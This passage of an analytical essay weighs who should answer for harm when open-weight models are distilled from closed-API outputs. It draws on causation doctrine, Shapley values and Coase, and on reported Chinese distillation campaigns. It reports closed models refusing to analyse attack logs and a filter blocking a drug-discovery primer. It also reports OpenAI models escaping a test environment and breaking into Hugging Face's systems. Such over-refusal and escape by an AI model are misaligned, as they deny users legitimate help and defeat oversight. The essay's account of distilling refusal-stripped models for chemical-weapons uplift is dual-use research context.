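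A provider that did examine the collection would struggle to tell distillers from students and chemists, who ask many of the same things. Suppose a million customers ask about chemistry and ten of them are preparing to train a dangerous model. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but Toner warned the Senate that many ways of clamping down on distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity as well.

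Filters with narrower aims already block honest users. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to have closed commercial models analyse the attack logs, they refused on security grounds. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company used a Chinese model for its defence instead. *The refusal nobody tests for*, from the newsletter Forward Future, describes a filter that blocked a primer on drug discovery, and criticises Amodei's case for safety testing for not accounting for such mistakes.

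Providers also attract criticism when they restrict distillation itself. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for hacking and bioweapons but objects to limits on using it to build competing language models. If a government made providers liable for distillation, it would push them towards more restrictions on building competing models.

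If a provider were charged for harm, it could buy insurance and raise its prices slightly instead of blocking chemistry questions, so honest customers would keep their access. This is a reasonable answer for moderate harms, but it fails for the worst ones, because the damage from a successful biological attack could exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay.

### Presenting a closed model as the safer one

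Clément Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models. In April 2026 he wrote on X that the idea that APIs are safer is "a hoax". He argued that if a company can't stop small teams from distilling its model, it certainly isn't stopping criminals or hostile states, who are far more sophisticated. In another post, he described APIs and limited releases as a business model and not a safety policy, and said they give a false impression of control.

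His inference is hasty, because a provider may be good at stopping people who want help with a weapon and still be poor at stopping distillers. Someone seeking a weapon has to ask for something dangerous, which a filter can recognise, while a distiller can ask for harmless things. AI Frontiers, though it favours open models, accepts that closed developers' access restrictions and filters measurably lower risk in several categories. The best-documented distillers were also well-funded laboratories, not small teams, and they used resellers that specialise in avoiding detection.

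A narrower version of Delangue's complaint still holds. If a company tells regulators that its model needs lighter treatment because the company can monitor use and cut people off, it should answer for harms that this control was supposed to prevent. The extent of its responsibility depends on what it has promised. Amodei promises little in his statement for Anthropic, and the mandatory tests he proposes would apply to closed models too. If those tests covered what an open model can learn from a closed model's outputs, they would hold Anthropic to roughly the standard that its critics want.

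When someone distills a closed model through its API, outsiders currently have little basis for judging whether the provider was careless. Interconnects argues that American companies should be able to sell API access without leaking their intellectual property, and calls on them to share more about why securing their APIs is so hard.

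## The case for charging the distiller or the whole chain

The distiller, not the releaser or the API provider, trains the dangerous model by combining two products that were both legal to supply, so it seems natural to blame the distiller. Other writers think it is a mistake to assign the risk to any single party, because the danger depends on all the models a misuser can get and on how well everyone else is defended.

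### When a later act breaks the chain

Courts in common-law countries usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but-for" test. It is little help with distillation, because if neither model could have been replaced, the harm required the open weights, the API and the distiller, so all three parties meet the test.

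Under a second doctrine, a later person's act can break the causal chain between an earlier person's act and the harm, which frees the earlier person from liability. According to the encyclopedia, the later person must make a significant difference to the outcome, act on a motive that the earlier person didn't supply, and be a responsible adult acting without coercion. They must also be highly culpable for the harm, which usually means they intended it, though recklessness is sometimes enough and carelessness is not.

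Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, buys answers from a closed model, and trains the open-weight model on them in order to attack a hospital's computers. This person meets every condition, and a court could decide that neither company is responsible.

The culpability condition causes trouble when the distiller and the attacker are different people. A company that distils a closed model to get a better coding assistant does not intend the cyberattack that a stranger later carries out with it. If the company was only careless, its training doesn't break the chain of causation, and the releaser and the API provider remain responsible. The stranger's attack does break the chain, but that excuses the distiller along with the other two, so an argument meant to blame the distiller can end up blaming only the attacker.

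One could answer that such a distiller is reckless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. It gives no figures, but Kaunismaa and colleagues had already published experimental evidence for a similar conclusion. A laboratory that knows this and publishes a distilled model without testing it is knowingly risking other people's safety, which is roughly what lawyers mean by recklessness.

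The earlier parties may also have their own duties. The legal publication Lawfare points out that AI developers already owe reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including in how they release their models. A court may refuse to excuse a company if a later crime was exactly the risk it should have guarded against.

### The campaigns against American models

The distiller is easiest to blame when it is a known company that lied to get the outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of this in February 2026, and accused the same three and four more in September. It says it attributed the campaigns to specific laboratories with high confidence.

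| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
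| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| September 2026 | SenseTime, MiniMax | No totals | Not given |

The September totals come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's figure, and Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of them. Distillation may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. The exchanges also differ in kind. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

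Anthropic's account makes it harder to say who the distiller is. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. The users in both cases did not know their questions were part of a distillation campaign.

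Zhipu's inclusion is also awkward, because the company, which trades as Z.AI outside China, is one of the two organisations behind the demanding framework for open-weight releases by Tse and colleagues. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned to other models as teachers when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

On 8 September 2026, the American government also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

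Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after R1 came out. Their list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run on their own hardware without access to an American company's API. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same week, mentions the Opus models and not Fable. These problems strengthen Fedasiuk's case for an independent body that can check such claims, though they don't clear the companies.

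China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and a neutral technique, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the American claims as smears.

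Chinese officials had given a milder version of this answer in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes July talks in Chengdu where American officials raised the issue. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

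The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common and that American companies do it too, as Nvidia did with its Nemotron models. But that would not excuse a company for obtaining the outputs with stolen credit cards. The ministry called the accusations groundless but did not specifically address the more serious part, the fake accounts.

### Distilling and cheating

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, separates the technique from the deception more carefully. He accepts that some Chinese laboratories are getting around the limits on American APIs and wants it stopped, but he sees the problem as "less the distillation and more the means of attack". He thinks nobody should be able to extract information that a developer chose to withhold. He treats paying for ordinary answers and training on them as a separate matter, and thinks most startups and research groups with modest budgets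 have very likely done it.

Lambert worries that lawmakers who keep hearing about "distillation attacks" will restrict the technique itself, or the Chinese open-weight models made with it. He expects Chinese companies to carry on regardless. The restrictions would hurt Western academics and small companies that build on those models, because replacing the models would take six months or more. Lambert has a stake in this because he helped build the Olmo models, which learned from both open and closed models.

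The Reuters report contains examples that support him. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and using those to train an Alibaba model. This may have broken OpenAI's terms of service, but the researchers published their method, which people running a covert campaign do not normally do.

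Lambert's distinction is a good guide to what distillers owe the companies they learn from, but a poor guide to what they owe the public. A dangerous model is no safer because its maker paid full price for the answers it was trained on. Distillers could reasonably have two separate duties, to get their data honestly and to take care over what the finished model can do. The accusations against Chinese companies are almost entirely about whether they got their data honestly.

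### Named companies and anonymous users

Holding the distiller responsible works fairly well when it is a company such as Alibaba, which has assets, foreign customers and future products to protect. Governments can threaten such a company with sanctions, although the Chinese commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

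Holding the distiller responsible works badly when nobody can identify them. *s1* used about a thousand answers, and Alibaba's alleged campaign involved about 150,000 times as many exchanges. In February Anthropic traced Moonshot partly by matching data attached to its requests with the public profiles of senior staff. That would be much harder with a small purchase from an ordinary account.

Even complete records might lead to the wrong party. Jackrong mostly used examples of Claude's reasoning that someone else had posted. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba had already used Claude's outputs in Qwen 3.5, the model Jackrong started from. If so, Jackrong's model may have learned from Claude twice, through different parties, and it would be hard to single out one of them as the distiller whose act broke the chain.

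If an anonymous distiller did everything deliberately, and the doctrine of intervening acts therefore applied perfectly, a court would excuse the companies. The victims would have nobody to sue, and the companies would have less reason to take precautions next time. The doctrine identifies the worst wrongdoer, but it doesn't settle who should be trying to prevent the harm. The American agencies seem to have seen this difference, since they blamed six Chinese companies but addressed their three immediate recommendations to American ones.

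### Safety as a property of the whole system

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can rarely say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. They reject the idea that finding the unsafe model settles who is responsible.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tempts the reader to open a harmful link. The email itself can be ordinary because the harm is in the linked page, which the model isn't shown. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about general biology.

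Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers try to do damage. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

The essay doesn't discuss distillation, but its argument also applies there, because a closed model that explains a chemical reaction can't detect whether its answer will end up in another model's training data. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

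On this view, the usual dispute about responsibility wrongly assumes that safety is a property of models. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like this assumption because it would make accountability simple. A company would be liable only if its model failed to meet a safety guarantee. Without the assumption, they admit, responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy". They think developers morally owe part of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but they know of no legal tool to make developers pay.

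As a partial remedy, they propose that everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They reason that catching misuse afterwards is easier than building a model that can't be misused, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from an account instead of judging each one alone. This would help while a distiller is collecting answers, but not once the distiller is running the finished model on a private computer.

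Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting. He called blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. Distillation supports his view, since an API provider can test what a student model learns from the provider's model before selling access.

The essay's argument about pathogens is also weaker than it was in 2024. It could say then that information about making them was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its models as if it might give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. When a model can help with the hard part, testing the model matters more. Defences outside the model are also weaker against pathogens than against phishing, because nothing stops a pathogen as easily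 as a filter stops an email.

### Whether anyone performs a shared duty

The practical objection to charging the whole chain is that if everyone shares the duty to prevent harm, no one may act on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that distillation will cause $90 million of harm, and that a releaser, an API provider and a cloud company could each prevent all of it by spending $40 million. One of them ought to do so. But if they expect to split the damages equally, each faces a loss of only $30 million, and none will spend $40 million to avoid it.

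CNAS describes six kinds of actor in the supply chain for illicit distillation, from American developers to Chinese laboratories, and concludes that no American company or government agency has enough visibility, authority or incentive to stop it alone. A commercial routing service may hold records that would identify a distiller, but it has no obligation to share them with the developer of the model being distilled. Contracts between developers and cloud companies can also leave it unclear which of them should stop a distillation campaign.

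The law's partial answer is joint and several liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's wrongful acts combine to cause one harm, each is commonly liable for all of it. The victim can collect the full amount from whichever of them can pay. A company that expected to be the only one within reach of a court would face the whole $90 million, so it would spend $40 million. But if all three companies could pay and later split the bill equally, each would again bear only $30 million.

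This rule is also hard on whoever is easiest to sue. If the distiller is anonymous or beyond the court's reach, a slightly careless releaser or API provider could end up paying for the distiller's deliberate crime.

Liability can also discourage companies from finding out what their models can do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence law as the main basis for developers' liability but warns that the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate properly. AI Snake Oil similarly concludes that a company is better off not testing its own model by trying to build the most dangerous system it can from it, because it may then have to admit that it is releasing something harmful.

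Both companies have this reason not to measure the risk from distillation. The releaser would rather not learn how much its weights improve when trained on a competitor's answers, and the API provider would rather not learn how much its answers can improve another model. An independent tester that evaluated the weights and the API together would not share this reluctance.

The objection is much weaker if each party has a different job that someone can check. A releaser could be required to test its weights with the best teachers available, an API provider to look for suspicious collections of answers, and a routing service to keep customer records and hand them over when a campaign comes to light. Anyone who publishes a distilled model could be required to test it first, even if they obtained every answer honestly. None of them could then excuse their own failure by pointing to someone else's,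 as is already true under the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Separate jobs still don't settle how to divide responsibility for the harm when several parties fail at once.

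## How marginal risk divides when both models are needed

When several parties have each failed at their own job, a court or regulator has to decide how much of the harm to assign to each. Marginal risk, the harm that would disappear if one party withdrew, can't always settle this, though it is the obvious measure. With distillation, the parties' marginal risks can add up to far more than the total harm, or to nothing, even when each is calculated correctly.

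### Six steps for assessing an open model

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, the method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
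3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their view, this did not make the six wrong, but none was enough evidence by itself that open models had increased the risk.

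"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) made trial assessments of two risks. It concluded that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But it found considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and people with no expertise could then use it. The conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models have since become much better at finding flaws, so that risk needs a new assessment.

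For distillation, the problem arises at step 2, because the risk that exists without open models includes any harm people can do with a closed API. Kapoor and colleagues let assessors choose other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and warn them not to assume that a closed release is intrinsically safer. But all six steps concern the risk that open models add, so an assessor could complete them without working out how much risk the API adds when the open weights are already available.

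### Two correct charges that add up to 17

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is one open-weight model and one closed API, and we can measure the expected harm from each combination.

| What is available | Harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Open model only | 1 |
| API only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

Removing the open model would cut the harm from 10 to 2, so its marginal risk is 8. Removing the API would cut the harm from 10 to 1, so its marginal risk is 9. Both figures are right, but they add up to 17, which is 7 more than the total harm, because each includes the 7 units of harm that need both models (10 − 1 − 2).

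Someone who wants to restrict open weights can therefore cite the 8, and someone who wants to restrict APIs can cite the 9. But neither number is a share of the total, so a marginal risk of 8 out of 10 for the releaser doesn't mean the API provider is responsible for only the other 2.

One way to avoid counting the 7 twice is to assign each party the harm it added when it released its model. If the open weights came first, the releaser gets 1 and the API provider gets 9. If the API came first, the provider gets 2 and the releaser gets 8. The shares now add up to 10, but they depend on release dates. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 three months before Google released the Gemini model whose outputs were used to train *s1*. If *s1* had caused any harm, most of it would have been assigned to Google, but if Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 four months later, most would have been assigned to Alibaba. The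 rule also gives every developer a reason to publish before its rivals do.

### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to remove the effect of timing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a measure of what each player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. Shapley was dividing winnings, but the same arithmetic divides harm. If *v* is the harm that a set of parties makes possible, and *P* is the set that arrived before party *i*, then

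charge to *i* = average of [*v*(*P* and *i* together) − *v*(*P*)],

where the average covers every possible order of arrival. With two parties there are only two orders:

- Releaser: (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5
- API provider: (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5

Each party pays for the harm its model could do alone, plus half of the 7 that needs both.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies three conditions together: parties that contribute equally must be charged equally, the charges must add up to the total, and the charges for two separate harms must be the same whether one calculates them separately or together. These conditions are reasonable, but the even split of the 7 comes from the first, not from any evidence about how careful either company was.

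A court could split the 7 unevenly. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version of the rule matches the two-step method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. That method apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility. If a court gave the API provider three times the releaser's weight, the provider would pay 2 + 5.25 = 7.25 and the releaser 1 + 1.75 = 2.75. The court would have to set the weights by its own judgement of the companies' conduct, which the parties already dispute.

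The division also depends on whether the distiller counts as a party, which the example has so far left out. If it does, the extra 7 divides three ways, since that risk would not occur without the distiller. The releaser's share is then 3.33, the API provider's 4.33 and the distiller's 2.33. The releaser's share has fallen by more than a quarter although its conduct is the same. The distiller has the smallest share, even though it may have acted deliberately, because an unweighted Shapley value divides risk by causal contribution and does not account for intent.

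Applying the rule to real models requires knowing the harm from every combination of them. Eight open models and three APIs make 2,048 combinations, counting the one with no models. Nobody has measured the harm from any of them. Researchers have measured how distillation changes test scores, but harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

### When another model would do just as well

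Distillers usually have a choice of open models. Suppose harm is 10 if the API and at least one of two equivalent open models exist, and zero otherwise. If either open model disappears, a distiller uses the other and the harm is still 10, so each open model has a marginal risk of zero. The API's marginal risk is 10 because removing it reduces the harm to zero.

The Shapley value gives a less extreme result. The three parties can arrive in six orders, and in each order the party that completes the combination adds all 10 units.

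| Order of arrival | Party that adds the 10 |
|---|---|
| Model A, Model B, API | API |
| Model B, Model A, API | API |
| Model A, API, Model B | API |
| Model B, API, Model A | API |
| API, Model A, Model B | Model A |
| API, Model B, Model A | Model B |

The API completes the combination in four of the six possible orders, so its share of the risk is 40/6, or 6.67. Each open model completes it in one, so its share is 10/6, or 1.67.

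Shapley found the same proportions in an imaginary market for gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a right glove and two have left gloves, the right glove is worth about 67 cents and each left glove about 17. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of left gloves would fall to zero because there are too many. An open model's marginal risk falls to zero for the same reason. The Shapley value gives the largest share of winnings to whoever holds the scarce item, so it also assigns that party the largest share of harm.

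The difference grows with the number of open models. With one API and *n* equivalent open models, each open model's share is 10 / (*n*(*n* + 1)).

| Equivalent open models | Marginal risk of each | Shapley charge to each | Charge to all open models | Charge to the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.11 | 8.89 |

This result makes the Shapley value awkward to use as a liability rule. Each new open model raises the API provider's liability, though the provider has done nothing new. A releaser could also cut its own liability from 5 to 3.33 by publishing the same model under two names, if the court treated the two names as separate parties.

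If there is a second, equivalent API, removing any one of the four models still leaves at least one open model and one API, so the harm stays at 10. Each company can truthfully say that its model added no harm. But removing both open models, or both APIs, would reduce the harm to zero. The Shapley value assigns 2.5 to each company.

Real models are rarely perfect substitutes. If Model B were slightly weaker, and distillation into it produced 9 units of harm instead of 10, Model A's marginal risk would be 1. Even the best model adds little risk when its rivals are close in ability.

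If a government can stop only one release, and an equivalent model is already public, stopping that release achieves nothing, so a marginal risk of zero is still correct. The figure is misleading when the government is choosing a rule for all releases, because such a rule would remove the substitutes too.

### Wright's test for causes

The but-for test, which courts usually apply first, fails here in the same way, since the harm would have happened even if any one of the four companies had been absent. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed what lawyers call the NESS test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. In *Causation and the Law* (2001), Fumerton and Kress described Wright's work as the most successful and influential recent work in the area.

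In one of Wright's examples, seven polluters each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to do the damage. No polluter's unit made a difference on its own. But each polluter is still a cause, because it belongs to a set of five that is enough to do the damage and would not be enough without it.

The test gives a similar answer if a distiller trained both open models on outputs from both APIs and either API's outputs would have been enough. Model A and one API are sufficient together but not alone, so both are causes. The same reasoning applies to the other open model and the other API.

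If the distiller used only Model A and one API, the other two models were available but unused, so they did not cause the harm. To apply Wright's test, a court would therefore need to know whose weights and whose outputs went into the harmful model. Jackrong's model shows how hard it could be to find out. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release has an even harder task, because the distiller hasn't yet chosen which models to use.

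A company can contribute to a harm without being liable for it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, insist on separating the factual question of who contributed to a harm from the moral and legal question of who should answer for it. They treat "it would have happened anyway" as part of the second question, and on their account it can excuse a wrongdoer only if the harm would almost certainly have come about through something for which nobody was legally responsible. A developer that released a model carelessly therefore could not excuse itself by citing an equally careless rival, though it might have a better defense if it could cite an older model that had been released with proper care.

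When tracing is impossible, courts sometimes divide liability by a rough measure. Wright and Puppe cite *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, a New York case about DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share, and did not excuse a company that could prove it had not supplied the drug in a particular plaintiff's case. A court could similarly divide liability for distillation by downloads and API sales. But one company's DES was much like another's, whereas a popular small model may be far less useful to a dangerous distiller than an obscure large one.

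In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez apportion harm among substitutes another way, using Shapley's rule to assess each wrongdoer's causal contribution. This lets a court put a number on each contribution instead of only listing the causes, as Wright's test does, but someone still has to estimate the harms used in the calculation.

### A fair division can leave nobody with a reason to act

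Even a perfect division of causation would not show who ought to prevent the harm, because that depends on what prevention costs. We can add costs to the earlier example with one open model and one API, where harm is 10 with both. These costs are also invented, and we assume each company bears the whole cost of its own precaution. The releaser could withhold its weights and lose 6 in benefits. The API provider could block all distillation at a cost of 4 and keep serving its other customers.

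| Who acts | Remaining harm | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Releaser only | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| API provider only | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The best outcome would be for the API provider alone to act. But if a court charged the companies by the Shapley value, neither would act, just as when the companies expect to split damages equally. Withholding the weights would cost the releaser 6 and save it only its charge of 4.5. Blocking distillation would cost the provider 4 and save it only 3.5, by reducing its charge from 5.5 to 2.

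Charging each company its full marginal risk creates a different problem. The releaser would spend 6 to escape a charge of 8, and the provider would spend 4 to cut its charge from 9 to 2. If both acted without consulting each other, the total would be 12, more than if neither had acted. They can avoid this if one acts first and the other notices, because the second precaution would no longer be worth its cost. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show where developers and other parties need to coordinate but can't make them do it.

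### Coase on reciprocal harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that restraining a party that harms another also does harm, so the real task is "to avoid the more serious harm". He thought people usually framed such problems wrongly by asking only how to restrain the harmful party. Honest users lose a model if a releaser withholds its weights, and honest customers lose answers if an API provider restricts its service.

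Coase's discussion of the English case *Bryant v. Lefever* fits distillation well. A man had lit fires in his house for decades without trouble. In 1876 his neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, which blocked the airflow and made his chimneys smoke. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. One judge reasoned that the wall and timber were harmless enough, and that the man caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires.

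Coase replied that both neighbours caused the smoke nuisance, because it required both the wall and the fires. The judges could blame the fires alone only by taking the wall as given. People who argue about distillation do the same when they take either the API or the weights as given and blame only the other.

Coase wanted both neighbours to count the full loss when deciding what to do. In the distillation example, the releaser would weigh 8 units of harm against the benefits of release, and the API provider would weigh 9 against the benefits of selling access. It no longer matters that these add up to 17, because each figure is the harm that depends on one company's decision, not that company's share of a total.

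Coase also argued that if people could bargain at no cost, they would reach the most valuable arrangement no matter who was liable. Suppose a court charges the 7 units of joint harm to the API provider, which then spends 4 to block distillation. If the court charges the releaser instead, the releaser owes 8, including its own 1 unit. Withholding its weights would cost it 6, but it would do better to pay the provider between 4 and 5 to block distillation. The provider blocks distillation in both cases, and the court's decision only changes who pays for it.

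Bargains of this kind would be very hard to make in practice. The victims don't know who they are, the distiller may be anonymous, and the company that will sell the most useful outputs may not have built its model yet. The parties would also need to value everything they would give up, and nobody has measured what honest users would lose from a withheld model or a restricted API. Kapoor and colleagues' framework can't be used to estimate this loss, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the opportunity cost of withholding a model.

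### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

If the parties can't bargain, the choice of whom to charge affects the outcome. In a 1970 book, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed charging the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe the aim as minimizing the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. In the invented example, that means charging the API provider for the joint harm, because the total is 7 if the provider acts and 8 if the releaser does. The provider's larger Shapley value does not affect this choice. If blocking distillation cost 6 and withholding the weights cost 4, the releaser would be the cheapest avoider, though each company's causal contribution would not change.

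Wright and Puppe object that causation becomes irrelevant in theories of this kind. If only cost mattered, a company could owe money for a harm it did nothing to cause, merely because it could have prevented the harm cheaply. However, Calabresi and Melamed also consider a society's views about the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice, which might count in favour of an API provider that a distiller had deceived.

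Applying the rule requires knowing what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Stout's suggestion that API providers may be the cheapest avoiders is plausible, but nobody has measured both quantities for both sides. When the cheapest avoider is uncertain, Calabresi and Melamed would charge whoever can most easily pay that party to act. Before release, that could be the releaser, which can find the companies already selling strong models but can't bargain with companies that don't yet exist.

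Timing can also change who the cheapest avoider is. Before the weights are public, the releaser can withhold them at a cost of 6. Afterwards no one can recall them, so the API provider may be the only company that can still prevent the harm. A court that looked for the cheapest avoider only after the harm would then hold the provider responsible, even if withholding the weights would have been far cheaper. To avoid rewarding releasers for giving up control, the court would have to compare the options as they stood before release.

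## How much of the danger comes from each model

Test scores show how much better an open model gets at a dangerous task after training on a closed model's answers, and how that gain changes with a different teacher, a different open model or weaker safeguards. They can't provide the harm figures needed to apply these rules for dividing responsibility.

Kaunismaa and colleagues presented the most relevant experiment at ICLR in 2026. They started with open-weight models that other people had already modified to stop refusing requests, trained them on answers that a closed model was willing to give, and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Since the models no longer refused anything, any improvement came from added ability rather than willingness.

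### The share of the gap that training closes

The experiment's main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the score difference between a weak and a strong model that the weak one closes after training. If *W* is the weak model, *F* is the same model after fine-tuning, *S* is the strong model, and *m* is the score on a test, then

PGR = [*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)] / [*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*)].

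In the earlier invented example, where a teacher that scored 60 raised an open model from 40 to 48, the PGR is 40%. A negative PGR means training made the open model worse, and a PGR above 100% means the open model outscored the strong model.

In the results below, the strong model is always Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) with its refusals bypassed. "Permitted" answers are those a closed model's safeguards let through.

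| Open model | What it trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Permitted answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Permitted answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Permitted answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
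| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | A second set of permitted answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| All four open models tested | Textbooks, or the open model's own answers | Little or negative |

The last row is the best evidence that the teacher matters. If the training procedure alone had produced the gain, the open models should have improved about as much when they trained on their own answers, and they did not. Training on textbooks, which are public, also did not work as well as training on the teacher's answers. But the textbooks went no further than undergraduate level, so an API provider could still argue that someone with access to the research literature would have needed its model less.

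Switching to a newer teacher nearly doubled the gain in the same Llama model, from 38.8% to 71.1%. In tests by Kaunismaa and colleagues, each newer teacher from Anthropic produced a larger gain than the one before, and so did each newer teacher from OpenAI. Because the Llama weights had not changed, this result supports the case for attributing the risk to the API provider.

The 71.1% is a share of the gap between the untrained Llama and the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the gap to Llama's teacher, Claude 4 Opus. If Opus scored twice as far above the untrained Llama as Sonnet did, Llama would have recovered about 36% of the gap to Opus, slightly less than before. So the result doesn't show that distillation became more efficient, because it may have closed a similar share of a much larger gap.

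### What the open model brings

The larger Llama recovered a larger share of its gap than the smaller one, which suggests that the choice of open model matters too. But the gaps differ in size, since a smaller model usually starts further behind. Suppose the closed model scores 60, the larger open model 40 and the smaller one 20. The larger one would gain about 8 points and reach 48, while the smaller one would gain about 10 and reach 30. The closed model would have added more to the smaller model, but the larger one would still be more dangerous.

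PGR also leaves out what the open model could already do before training. In a separate check on harmless published chemistry, graded the same way, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.8 out of 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6. If the scores on the dangerous tasks were similar, recovering 38.8% of the gap would bring Llama to about 1.5, and more than half of that score would come from the model as released.

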